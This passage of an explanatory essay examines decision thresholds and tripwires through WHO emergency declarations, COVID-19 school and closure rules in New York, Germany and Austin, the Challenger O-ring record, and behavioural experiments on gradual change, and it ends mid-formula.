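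The WHO had in effect turned a tripwire into a descriptive scale like New Zealand's. The change removed the main reason for governments to lobby over the phase, and let a country with no cases respond differently from one with full hospitals. But it left each government to set its own threshold, and any government without one would have to improvise. During the COVID-19 pandemic, cities and countries set many such thresholds for closing schools and businesses.

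### An emergency judged by committee

The WHO declares emergencies under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement on diseases that cross borders. The regulations define a public health emergency of international concern as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The legal analysis *A Lesson Not Learned* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) explains that the definition is deliberately broad, partly to encourage countries to report outbreaks early.

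An emergency committee of outside experts advises the director-general, who makes the decision. The director-general must also consider information from the affected country, the scientific evidence and the risk of international spread. The Regulations do not specify how certain the director-general must be, or what should happen if the committee is divided.

#### COVID-19 in January 2020

The committee met on 22 January 2020 to consider the new coronavirus in China and was almost evenly split. It was still divided when it met again the next day, by which time the WHO had received reports of 584 cases, all but nine of them in China. Some members thought it too early to declare an emergency with so few cases abroad, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare one.

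The virus had already crossed several borders, so the evidence met at least the international spread part of the definition. The disagreement was largely about whether to act on a risk that had only begun to appear. Members also complained that they had to choose between a full emergency and nothing, and suggested an intermediate level of alert.

The committee met again on 30 January and recommended a declaration, which Tedros made the same day. By then China had confirmed more than 7,700 cases, and the virus was spreading from person to person in several other countries. Reported cases had risen about thirteenfold in a week. Some of that increase came from better testing, but it shows how far an exponentially growing disease can spread during a short wait for clearer evidence.

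An independent panel concluded in 2021 that the WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January. It also found that many countries did little in February, even after the declaration. Many governments acted only in March, around the time Tedros first called the outbreak a pandemic, a word with no legal force under the Regulations. An earlier declaration would have helped only if governments had been readier to act on it.

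#### Mpox in July 2022

In June 2022 the emergency committee advised against declaring an emergency over mpox, a viral disease that was spreading in countries where it had rarely appeared. But it listed signs that should prompt it to reconsider, including faster growth in cases, spread to more countries and more severe disease. These signs were close to tripwires, although they had no numerical thresholds and would lead only to another discussion.

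About 3,000 people had been reported infected when the committee first met. By the second meeting, on 21 July, the total had passed 14,500 across 72 countries. The outbreak had clearly grown and spread, but it had not become more severe. Nine members opposed a declaration and six supported it. Those against pointed out that few patients became seriously ill and that most cases were still among men who have sex with men, whom a declaration might stigmatize. Those in favor thought that the outbreak met the definition and that countries still had a chance to keep the disease from becoming established.

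Tedros declared an emergency on 23 July 2022 although a majority of the committee was opposed, the first time a director-general had done so without the committee's support. In 2020 he had held off when the committee was divided. The definition of an emergency was the same, but the burden of proof had moved to those who opposed declaring one. Tedros may well have learned from COVID-19 that waiting was the worse error, but nobody had written that lesson into the rules, so another director-general could return to the earlier practice.

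Cases fell from August, and Tedros ended the emergency in May 2023. The decline doesn't show which side was right, because vaccination and changes in behavior would probably have reduced cases somewhat even without a declaration.

### The pandemic emergency tier

The WHO's members amended the Regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025. They are in force for 184 of the 197 parties, according to a WHO slide presentation, *Update from the World Health Organization*. The United States rejected them, although *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)* (Burci, 2026) reports that it had started the process.

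The amendments added a higher level of alert, the *pandemic emergency*. An outbreak of a communicable disease must first qualify as an international emergency, and must then meet four further conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of those countries' health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
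- It requires rapid international action that involves the whole of government and society.

This definition corrects the main fault of phase 6 by requiring more than spread. The phrase "high risk" also lets the director-general act before the harm occurs. But the Regulations do not give a probability for "high", so people who agree about an outbreak could still disagree about whether it qualifies. The negotiators added the new level above the existing emergency, although the committee of January 2020 had wanted one below it.

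The new tier may also bring back the financial stakes of 2009. Under the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in 2025, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20 percent of their production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. If that part takes effect, manufacturers and their home countries will have a reason to want the declaration delayed, and poorer countries will have a reason to want it early.

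#### Ebola in 2026

The first emergency under the amended Regulations was an epidemic of Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda, caused by Bundibugyo virus, which had no approved vaccine or treatment. On 17 May 2026 Tedros declared an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency. He had consulted both governments but not an emergency committee. He said in a briefing three days later that no director-general had previously declared an emergency without first consulting a committee (WHO, 2026).

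The WHO had little evidence to go on. Its *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists eight confirmed cases in the DRC, 246 suspected ones and two confirmed cases in Uganda. It originally included a case in Kinshasa, the DRC's capital, which the WHO removed after a second test came back negative. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and the two patients in Uganda had no apparent link to each other. The WHO inferred that the outbreak was probably much larger than reported, so it treated the gaps in the data as a reason to act, whereas in January 2020 the committee's doubts had led to delay.

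The committee met on 19 May and agreed with both parts of the decision. According to Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat* (2026), its chair, Lucille Blumberg, said its main aim had been "to support the decision" and to decide whether this was an international emergency. Declaring first saved a few days, but a committee that meets after the announcement is a weaker check, because disagreeing would mean asking the director-general to reverse a public decision.

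Tedros was right about the size of the outbreak. The WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in the DRC by 17 November. The epidemic grew despite the early alarm, and the WHO attributed this above all to insecurity in the affected areas.

In August the committee called the epidemic's growth a matter of grave concern, but Tedros decided that the epidemic still did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency, according to the WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). He renewed the international emergency in November. The decision not to use the higher tier fits its criteria, which require wide spread in several countries or a high risk of it. The DRC was struggling badly, with 452 of the 720 deaths in the most recent three weeks occurring outside treatment centers, but Uganda had stopped transmission by July,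 and Kenya and Nigeria, which the virus reached later, had reported no new cases since early November.

The outbreak has been a weak test of the pandemic emergency tier because it was severe in one country and limited elsewhere. In its May statement, WHO also gave detailed reasons for declaring an international emergency but none for deciding against a pandemic emergency. Governments therefore learned little about how much spread abroad would have led WHO to declare one.

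With its declaration, the WHO advised countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade, but this advice is not binding. Within days the United States barred travelers from the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan on the basis of nationality, and Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same countries for 90 days, according to Völkerrechtsblog. Blanket restrictions may discourage countries from reporting future outbreaks, according to the same analysis. The WHO relies on those reports to decide whether to declare an emergency, so if declarations reliably lead to travel bans, it may have less evidence for its next decision.

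## COVID-19 closure thresholds in New York City and Germany

During the COVID-19 pandemic, New York City planned to close its schools when the seven-day average share of positive tests reached 3 percent. The mayor closed them as planned, under heavy criticism, and dropped the threshold eleven days later. In Germany, state leaders agreed to reverse reopening if weekly cases rose above 100 per 100,000 people, but several then found ways around the agreement, and a federal law replaced it.

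### How New York chose 3 percent

Mayor Bill de Blasio announced on 31 July 2020 that schools would reopen in September only if the city's rate was below 3 percent, and would close again if it reached 3 percent. The rate was 1 percent that day and had been under 3 percent since 10 June, according to the New York City Office of the Mayor's *Transcript* (2020). Good Morning America's *New York City public schools close, perplexing public health experts* lists thresholds of 5 percent for the WHO, 7 percent for Arizona and 15 percent for Iowa.

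The mayor's adviser Jay Varma later explained the choice of 3 percent in a briefing published by the New York City Office of the Mayor. Officials had predicted how many tests the city would do by September and judged that 3 percent would then be a reasonable sign of how widely the virus was spreading. They did not know how well masks and distancing would work in classrooms. They also expected that at higher rates, so many individual classrooms and buildings would have to close that teaching would be badly disrupted anyway.

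The 3 percent figure was also meant to persuade people to return to schools. De Blasio called it a "social contract" with parents and staff, and said he had deliberately set it lower than anyone else had. The teachers' union had pressed for cautious rules that summer, according to City & State's *Avoidable or inevitable* (2020). In *Where did NYC's 3% school shutdown threshold come from*, the journalist David Zweig points out that the mayor stressed his constant talks with the union in July, but said in November that the unions had not proposed the figure. Both statements could be true. Zweig's stronger point is that federal guidance classed a rate between 3 and 5 percent as "lower" risk, one step above the lowest category, and did not recommend closing schools at any particular rate.

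De Blasio's promise to close schools at a set threshold was the kind that Kydland and Prescott analyzed. It helped most in September, when teachers and families decided to return, while the downside of keeping it came in November, after they were already back. He still had a reason to keep it then, because he would have to ask the same people to trust him when schools reopened again.

### A reading of exactly 3.00

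The average was 2.6 percent on 12 November, 2.83 percent on the 13th and 2.57 percent on the 15th. On the 16th it was 2.8 percent, and health officials revised the previous day's figure up to 2.9 percent as late results arrived. In *Status Of Schools Hangs In The Balance* (Kim and Cruz, 2020), an epidemiologist said people should wait several days before interpreting the data. Parents had to plan childcare day by day, based on each morning's figure.

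On 18 November the average was exactly 3.00 percent. City staff spent part of the day rechecking the figure while parents waited for a repeatedly delayed announcement. De Blasio had said on the radio five days earlier that schools would close if the average "went above" 3 percent, but on other occasions he had said they would close when it reached 3 percent. At 3.00 percent, only the second version required closure. He closed the schools from the next day, when the average was 3.01 percent.

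New York State had a different figure for the city, 2.5 percent. It counted tests by the day laboratories reported the results, while the city counted them by the day people took the test. City & State, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Governor Andrew Cuomo's office proposed switching to the state's method, which might have kept schools open for a few more weeks. De Blasio refused, saying that the city had based its rule on its own count and that each morning's figure would decide the matter, even if officials revised it later. This left less to argue about, though it did not make the data more accurate. Changing the method on the day the figure reached the threshold would have been hard to distinguish from changing the threshold.

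### Low transmission in schools

By then the strongest objection to closing schools was that few people in them were infected. By 13 November, 0.16 percent of random tests in schools had come back positive, while indoor restaurants and gyms remained open under state rules. Cuomo suggested that schools should close only if 3 percent of their own students and staff tested positive.

Later data mostly supported the critics. Varma, Thamkittikasem and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 Infections among Students and Staff in New York City Public Schools*, analyzed tests of 234,132 people between October and December 2020 and found that 0.4 percent were positive. Of 36,423 people who had been in close contact with a case at school, 191, or 0.5 percent, later tested positive. Some of the researchers were city officials, and Varma had helped choose the threshold, but the results went against the fears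 behind it. The results apply to schools with strict precautions, where students attended only one to three days a week. School infections also rose as the virus spread through the city, from 0.19 percent of tests in mid-October to 0.67 percent in mid-December. The citywide rate was relevant to the danger inside schools but a poor proxy for it.

De Blasio knew about the low school rate before he closed the buildings. Asked on the radio why he didn't revise the rule, he said "part of keeping trust is staying consistent", according to the New York City Office of the Mayor. On 29 November he announced that elementary schools would reopen on 7 December and that the city would drop the 3 percent threshold. The average was then 3.9 percent, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC elementary school students can head back to buildings Dec. 7* (2020).

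The city replaced the threshold with a plan to test 20 percent of the students and staff in each school every week, instead of every month, and to close individual classrooms and buildings when cases appeared. In a CNN interview published by the New York City Office of the Mayor, de Blasio said that a single number no longer had as much meaning. The teachers' union, which had held him to 3 percent two weeks earlier, supported the plan. The only remaining citywide trigger was the state's, which would close schools at 9 percent, according to Chalkbeat's *Could NYC school buildings shutter again?* (2020). Middle schools stayed closed until February 2021 and high schools until March.

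The new plan was probably better than the old one, but apart from the extra testing, the case for it was much the same on 18 November as on the 29th. De Blasio could have changed the rule in October, when the average was well below 3 percent and school tests were already coming back negative. Nobody could then have accused him of moving the threshold to avoid closing schools. He had also never set conditions for reopening. When reporters asked why, he said that closure had at first "seemed far off", according to the New York City Office of the Mayor. The city therefore had to work out the conditions for reopening while schools were shut, under pressure from parents who wanted them open.

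### Germany's voluntary brake

On 3 March 2021 Chancellor Angela Merkel and the leaders of Germany's 16 states agreed to lift restrictions in steps. Their agreement, the Bundesregierung's *Videoschaltkonferenz der Bundeskanzlerin mit den Regierungschefinnen und Regierungschefs der Länder* (2021), included a *Notbremse*, or emergency brake. If a state or region's seven-day total was above 100 new cases per 100,000 people for three days in a row, the stricter rules in force until 7 March would return from the second working day afterwards.

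Germany's brake was more precise than New York's rule because it required three readings above the threshold, so a single noisy figure could not trigger it, and it specified which restrictions would return. But the agreement was political, so each state had to write the brake into its own regulations.

Hamburg applied the emergency brake on 20 March, soon after the city's incidence passed 100. Brandenburg, the state around Berlin, lowered its threshold from 200 to 100 on 19 March because more contagious variants were spreading, according to the state's official gazette, the Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt für das Land Brandenburg (2021). The state also chose to reverse reopening district by district, which the words "state or region" allowed. The district of Prignitz reimposed restrictions on 30 March for at least 14 days, according to Landkreis Prignitz's *Drei Tage Inzidenz über 100* (2021).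 In Märkisch-Oderland the brake began on 2 April but was "suspended, so to speak" over Easter, according to Gemeinde Rüdersdorf's *Emergency brake comes into force in MOL on 2 April* (2021). By then all but one of Brandenburg's districts were above 100.

Other states replaced closure with testing. North Rhine-Westphalia let districts above 100 keep shops and museums open to people with a recent negative test. Berlin also kept its shops open to customers who showed a negative test. Saarland reopened outdoor dining, cinemas and gyms statewide on 6 April for people who had tested negative.

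Merkel and the state leaders had met again on 22 March and agreed that the states must apply the brake consistently. But the same agreement, the Bundesregierung's *Videokonferenz der Bundeskanzlerin mit den Regierungschefinnen und Regierungschefs der Länder* (2021), allowed temporary trials of reopening with tests in "some selected regions". Saarland treated the whole state, with almost a million people, as one of these regions and used the exception to reopen.

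These leaders had a reasonable argument. Many of the oldest Germans had received a vaccine, so 100 cases now led to fewer deaths than 100 cases in January, and wider testing found infections that would previously have been missed. According to the March agreements, hospitals could cope with a higher case rate than before, but cases were growing exponentially, so hospitals would reach their limit only a little later. If cases double every two weeks, for example, raising the threshold from 100 to 200 gives a government only two more weeks.

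### The federal law of April 2021

At the end of March, Merkel complained on television that some states were interpreting the brake too loosely. Parliament then amended the Infection Protection Act, and the new rules took effect on 23 April. Once a district had been above 100 for three consecutive days, the rules applied there two days later. The Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health agency, published the figures, so no state government had to decide whether to act.

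Above 100, a household could meet only one other person, people had to stay home from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. with some exceptions, and most leisure facilities closed. Above 165, schools had to stop most classroom teaching. A district could lift the restrictions after five consecutive working days below the relevant threshold. States could set their own rules below 100 and stricter ones above it. The law expired on 30 June.

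The statutory brake removed the three choices that states had used to weaken the voluntary brake: which threshold to adopt, which area to apply it to, and whether testing could replace closure. Brandenburg's premier, Dietmar Woidke, welcomed the uniform rules, according to his office, the Staatskanzlei Brandenburg. State leaders who expect neighboring states to stay open have a reason to prefer a law that binds every state.

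The law made the response more uniform, but how much it reduced infections is much less clear. The national case rate peaked at about 169 on 26 April and fell below 100 in mid-May. Most people counted at the peak must have caught the virus before the law took effect. Some states had already acted. Brandenburg imposed a night curfew in districts above 100 from 19 April, according to Landesregierung Brandenburg's *Coronavirus* (2021). Vaccination, more testing in schools, and warmer weather that let people meet outdoors may also have reduced infections. About a fifth of Germans had received a first vaccine dose when the law began, and more than two fifths had by the end of May. The law also added curfews and other restrictions as well as making the trigger automatic, so even a good measurement of its total effect would not show how much came from the automatic trigger.

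#### The Constitutional Court

The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the curfews, contact limits and school closures in two decisions dated 19 November 2021, almost five months after the law had expired. The judges called the restrictions serious intrusions on basic rights but found them proportionate in a situation of extreme danger. They also recognized for the first time that children have a constitutional right to schooling, and held that the closures had not violated it.

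The court held that when scientific knowledge is uncertain, parliament may choose among defensible assessments if it has a sound enough basis for its choice. It did not decide that 100 or 165 was the correct number. It gave weight to the law's short duration and its restriction to districts with many cases. The judges also accepted that the law applied directly, without a local order that residents could challenge in an administrative court. A real drawback of an automatic trigger is that taking away local officials' power to ignore the threshold also prevents them from correcting a bad result.

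### Austin's optimized stages

Researchers calculated the thresholds for Austin, Texas, while New York and Germany chose theirs largely by judgment. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity with minimal closures* (Yang and others, 2021) describes the system Austin had used since May 2020. The city moved into stricter stages as the seven-day average of daily new COVID-19 hospital admissions rose.

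The researchers simulated many possible epidemics and looked for the thresholds that kept strict measures as short as possible without overwhelming intensive care. In simplified form, if *D* is the number of days under strict measures, *I* the highest number of intensive care patients, *K* the number of beds and *ε* the accepted risk of running out, the problem is to

minimize E[*D*] subject to P(*I* > *K*) ≤ *ε*.

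Suppose, in an invented example, that the city accepts a 5 percent risk of running out of beds. In its simulation, triggering the strictest stage at 40 admissions a day leads to an average of 95 days in that stage and a 1 percent risk. A threshold of 60 leads to 70 days and a 4 percent risk, and one of 80 leads to 55 days and a 12 percent risk. The city should choose 60, because 80 exceeds the accepted risk and 40 adds 25 unnecessary days of restrictions. Someone who objects to 60 has to dispute the simulation, the number of beds or the 5 percent limit.

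In the simulations, the optimized thresholds were very likely to keep intensive care within capacity if the public complied. The researchers compared them with France's thresholds, which used intensive care occupancy, and with a popular indicator for reopening schools and businesses. These alternatives either led to more restrictions than necessary or triggered them too late to prevent a severe surge. Hospital admissions rise before intensive care fills up, and they depend less than positive tests do on how many people get tested.

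A different indicator could have changed New York's decision. On the day de Blasio announced the closure, the city reported 114 hospital admissions for suspected COVID-19, well below its warning level of 200. But admissions lag behind infections by a week or more. Austin's threshold was calculated to protect hospital beds, and a city that wanted to prevent infections among teachers would probably get a different one.

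Austin published its average and used the stages to guide its public advice, updating the thresholds as conditions changed. Its mayor and its chief health official coauthored the paper, so the city's leaders understood the system and had an interest in its success. They had less control over what happened when a threshold was crossed, because the stages were largely recommendations and the governor's orders limited what a Texas city could require. In late December 2020 Austin moved to stage 5, the strictest, and local officials ordered restaurants to stop dine-in service after 10:30 p.m. over the New Year weekend. The state sued, and the Texas Supreme Court blocked the order on 1 January.

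## The Challenger launches and experiments on gradual change

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The designers had expected no gas to reach the rubber seals in these joints, so the original threshold for damage was zero. In the four years before the launch, NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, had accepted more and more damage, and each safe return seemed to show that they were right.

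### Four years of damaged seals

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup called the secondary, sealed each *field joint* between segments. Similar rings sealed the joint at the nozzle, and putty shielded the rings from heat. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, published the record of every flight. The table lists the flights with damage in these joints. *Erosion* means gas burned away part of a ring, and *blow-by* means gas got past the primary ring.

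| Flight | Launch | Joint temperature | Field joints | Nozzle joints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2 | Nov 1981 | 70°F | Erosion | None |
| STS-6 | Apr 1983 | 67°F | None | Heating |
| 41-B | Feb 1984 | 57°F | Erosion | Erosion |
| 41-C | Apr 1984 | 63°F | Heating | Erosion |
| 41-D | Aug 1984 | 70°F | Erosion | Erosion, blow-by |
| 51-C | Jan 1985 | 53°F | Erosion, blow-by | Blow-by |
| 51-D | Apr 1985 | 67°F | None | Erosion |
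| 51-B | Apr 1985 | 75°F | None | Erosion, blow-by |
| 51-G | Jun 1985 | 70°F | None | Erosion, blow-by |
| 51-F | Jul 1985 | 81°F | None | Heating |
| 51-I | Aug 1985 | 76°F | None | Erosion |
| 61-A | Oct 1985 | 75°F | Blow-by | Erosion |
| 61-B | Nov 1985 | 76°F | None | Erosion, blow-by |
| 61-C | Jan 1986 | 58°F | Erosion | Erosion, blow-by |

Nine other flights came back with no damage to these rings, and one pair of boosters sank before anyone could inspect them.

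On the second flight, gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring, the deepest erosion ever found in a recovered field joint. Nobody mentioned it at the top-level review before the next launch. In 1982 managers at Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster program, accepted that the secondary ring might not seal once rising pressure had bent the joint, and they reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup. NASA's rules required a backup, so in March 1983 NASA waived that requirement. Many managers still believed the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases.

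After the erosion of February 1984, Thiokol justified further flights with a numerical limit. It had calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. The margin was about 5 percent, and the rings were not supposed to burn at all. Later tests raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches.

NASA's safety check made the damage more common. Technicians tested the rings by forcing air into the joint, which blew holes in the putty, and at ignition hot gas jetted through those holes onto the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 to 88 percent. Engineers knew about this effect but kept the higher pressure because a test at lower pressure could miss a ring that wasn't sealing.

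The January 1985 launch was the coldest so far, and gas got past the primary rings in two field joints. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made this blow-by more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way. It called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable". Its analysis ran to 18 pages at one review, but only one page reached the top-level review, and that page had nothing about temperature.

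Three months later, on flight 51-B, a primary O-ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed. The maximum erosion in Thiokol's latest model was 0.070 inches. The secondary ring held the gas, but it eroded too.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared these decisions to Russian roulette, because NASA treated each flight it survived as a reason to worry less about the next. A run of successes is weak evidence about a small risk. If every launch had carried a 2 percent chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights would still have been 0.98²⁴, or about 62 percent.

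### A launch constraint and six waivers

In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a *launch constraint* because of the 51-B damage. According to a 1980 Marshall letter, a constraint applied until engineers had resolved the problem or had enough reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. It was the nearest thing NASA had to a tripwire for the seals. Mulloy then waived it for each of the six flights before Challenger's last.

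He told the commission that the constraint required him to check, before each launch, whether recent damage was within NASA's experience and whether the earlier analysis still held. This test was much easier to pass than the one in the letter. Five of the six flights came back with more damage, so nobody could have concluded that the problem would not recur. But the damage was always within NASA's experience, because that experience now included 51-B.

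Mulloy had imposed the constraint himself and he alone decided whether to lift it, whereas Schelling's buyer had to make his bet with someone else. The officials above Mulloy could have questioned the waivers, but they did not know the constraint existed.

The constraint also applied only to the nozzle joint, but Challenger's failure was in a field joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out that if the erosion model had failed for the nozzle, its predictions for the field joint were suspect too. Mulloy replied that a low-pressure leak check had missed the bad nozzle seal, and that the field joints were already getting the stronger check.

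In December 1985 Thiokol proposed closing the problem, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. When the commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy called the entry an error, but because of it, nobody raised the constraint at Challenger's readiness review.

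### The night of 27 January 1986

The forecast for launch time the next morning was 26°F. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rings would be too stiff to follow the metal as the joint opened. In bench tests, a ring stayed in contact at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and had not regained it after ten minutes at 50°F. On a conference call that evening, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which the shuttle had flown.

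The evidence was ambiguous. Flight 61-A had shown blow-by at 75°F, and O-rings had sealed at 30°F in two laboratory tests, though not in a real joint. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest against launching, admitted he could not quantify his concern. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation against launching, but would not launch against the company's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was creating a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, one that might keep the shuttle from flying until April.

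Mulloy's objection was partly reasonable, because 53°F was only the lowest temperature NASA had experience with, and nothing showed that the danger began there. But NASA already had another limit. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, understood that the motor was qualified only for 40 to 90°F. Mulloy answered that this range referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. That much propellant barely cools in a few hours, however cold the air, so a limit on its temperature does not protect the seals. If the 40°F minimum had clearly applied to every part of the motor, it would have prevented the launch without any argument about 53°F.

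Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. After about half an hour Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching.

Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol could not. Feynman remarked that no such proof was possible, because five of the joints did not fail. A prediction that every cold joint would leak would have been wrong, even though the shuttle was lost.

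The commission also found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call. The two senior officials responsible for the launch, Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, never heard about Thiokol's objection. The launch director, Gene Thomas, did not hear about it either, and testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known about it.

### What the undamaged flights showed

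On the eve of the launch, the managers compared the temperatures of only those flights that had suffered damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. Including the undamaged flights shows that damage was more common at lower temperatures. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage in their field joints, compared with three of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA recovered. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is 35 in 8,855, or about 1 in 250. NASA had all the data for this calculation, which takes a few minutes.

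In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the same 23 flights to estimate the risk. They fitted a logistic regression, which in its simplest form is

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bT*,

where *p* is the probability of damage, *T* is the temperature, and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit the data. A negative *b* means that damage becomes more likely as the temperature falls, and they found strong evidence that it does. They then estimated the risk that a field joint would fail catastrophically. It was at least 13 percent at 31°F, the temperature of Challenger's joints at launch, and at least 2 percent at 60°F.

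These figures are uncertain, because 31°F is 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch and the curve may not continue in the same way. But at a 13 percent risk, the launch would probably have succeeded, so it was unreasonable to ask for proof beforehand that it would fail. Waiting was still the better choice. By the rule Marzocchi and Woo applied to evacuations, a delay that cuts the risk by 11 percentage points is worthwhile unless it costs more than 11 percent of the value of the shuttle and its crew. A temperature limit would not have made the joint safe, however, since a 2 percent risk on every flight is still very high.

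### Misconduct or drift

The Rogers Commission concluded that waiving the constraint had compromised flight safety, and that Thiokol had reversed its recommendation to accommodate a major customer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan set out to study the launch as a case of organizational misconduct, but after years in the archives she decided that the launch was a mistake rather than misconduct. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) retraces the research behind her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Engineers found an anomaly, analyzed it and judged the risk acceptable. When the next flight returned safely, that judgment became a precedent for accepting the anomaly again. Vaughan calls this process the *normalization of deviance*.

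Vaughan disputes the commission's view that people broke the rules. At NASA, she argues, a constraint required an extra review but did not ground the shuttle, and a waiver was a signed record that the review took place. She also found that the engineers who opposed the launch had written the earlier assessments that called the erosion acceptable. The commission missed this earlier agreement partly because, of the 15 working engineers on the call, it heard only the seven who had opposed launching.

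Vaughan seems right that Mulloy followed the procedure. But his reviews did not meet the standard set in the 1980 letter, so the standard loosened even though NASA kept following the procedure. Her own theory explains this drift well. She is less convincing about a July 1985 memo in which Boisjoly warned of a catastrophe. Vaughan says "catastrophe" was a routine category NASA applied to hundreds of parts. Yet in the same memo Boisjoly described his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which does not read like routine language. When he saw her manuscript, he objected that she made the engineers "sound like puppets".

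Vaughan's account explains the years of damaged seals better than the night before the launch, when several people recognized the danger and said so. It is also more troubling for anyone designing a tripwire than the view that reckless managers abandoned a standard more careful ones would have kept. If Vaughan is right, careful managers would have loosened the standard too, and the organization needed a judge who had not taken part in the earlier decisions.

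### Judging by what is common

An experiment can separate the effect of gradual change from the effects of schedules, money and rank, which a case study can't do. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 people 1,000 dots each, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the blue ones became rarer for some participants, who began to call dots blue that they would have rejected earlier. In further studies, the effect persisted when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them to be. It also appeared when people judged whether 800 faces were threatening or whether 240 research proposals were ethical.

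This suggests that people whose job is to look for danger may raise more false alarms as danger becomes rarer. At NASA the damage was becoming more common, so a closer comparison is the study where Levari and colleagues made blue dots more frequent. Participants became less likely to call a given dot blue, much as a little erosion no longer looked alarming once most flights had some.

The direction of the shift depends on the task. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that in visual search people usually miss more targets when targets are rare, which is the opposite of what happened with the dots. Replication evidence is limited. In 2024 Clearer Thinking, which repeats published psychology experiments, tested a related finding about women's judgments of body size. The effect was not significant in its sample of 201 participants, compared with 419 in the original, which the replicators attributed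 to a design that showed too few of the ambiguous images. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change* is an open call for researchers to repeat the 2018 study itself.

The participants were individuals judging by eye, whereas NASA's engineers measured erosion to a thousandth of an inch. The engineers kept measuring accurately but came to accept more erosion. Telling participants to be consistent didn't work, which is a reason for organizations to write their thresholds down as numbers, but the experiments don't show how to keep people from changing those numbers in a meeting.

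### Gradual and sudden misconduct

In 2009 Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman tested whether people accept misconduct more readily when it grows slowly. Participants approved or rejected other people's estimates of the money in a jar over 16 rounds. They earned more by approving high estimates, but risked a $5 fine if a check showed they had approved an exaggerated one. The estimates rose to the same suspicious level either in small steps or in one jump. Participants were about twice as likely to approve the inflated estimates after a gradual rise as after a jump.

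The 2009 paper's result looks very like the O-ring record, but it needs independent confirmation. In 2023 the blog Data Colada reported signs of tampering in the data for four papers Gino coauthored, not including the 2009 paper. A Harvard investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct, and the university revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino denies falsifying data.

Related experiments have produced conflicting results. David Welsh and colleagues reported in 2015 that people cheated more when the temptation increased gradually. But in four studies published in 2017, Nils Köbis and colleagues found that people were more likely to commit serious bribery when the opportunity came suddenly than when they had already taken smaller steps. Neither team repeated the 2009 design.

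Even if the 2009 result is sound, it explains only part of what happened at NASA. Gino and Bazerman attributed the effect partly to people failing to notice slow change. But Thiokol's engineers noticed, measured and reported the erosion, and still talked themselves into accepting it.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

In a 2012 experiment, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how people cooperate against a shared danger when they don't know where it begins. The 400 students played in groups of ten. Each could contribute to a common fund or keep the money, and everyone in the group lost money if the fund fell short of a threshold. When players knew that the threshold was 150 units, most groups reached it. When they knew only that it was somewhere between 100 and 200, cooperation collapsed. Uncertainty about the size of the loss harmed cooperation much less.

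A simplified version of the game shows why. Suppose a unit costs a player €1, missing the threshold costs each player €15, and the group has contributed just enough to be safe. If everyone knows the threshold, a player who withholds one unit saves €1 and loses €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be any of 100 values, withholding one unit raises the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point, which costs that player 15 cents on average. Each player therefore has reason to withhold, although the ten of them together lose €1.50 for every €1 saved. If *L* is the loss, *c* the cost of a unit and *w* the number of possible values, contributing the last unit pays only when

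*L*/*w* > *c*,

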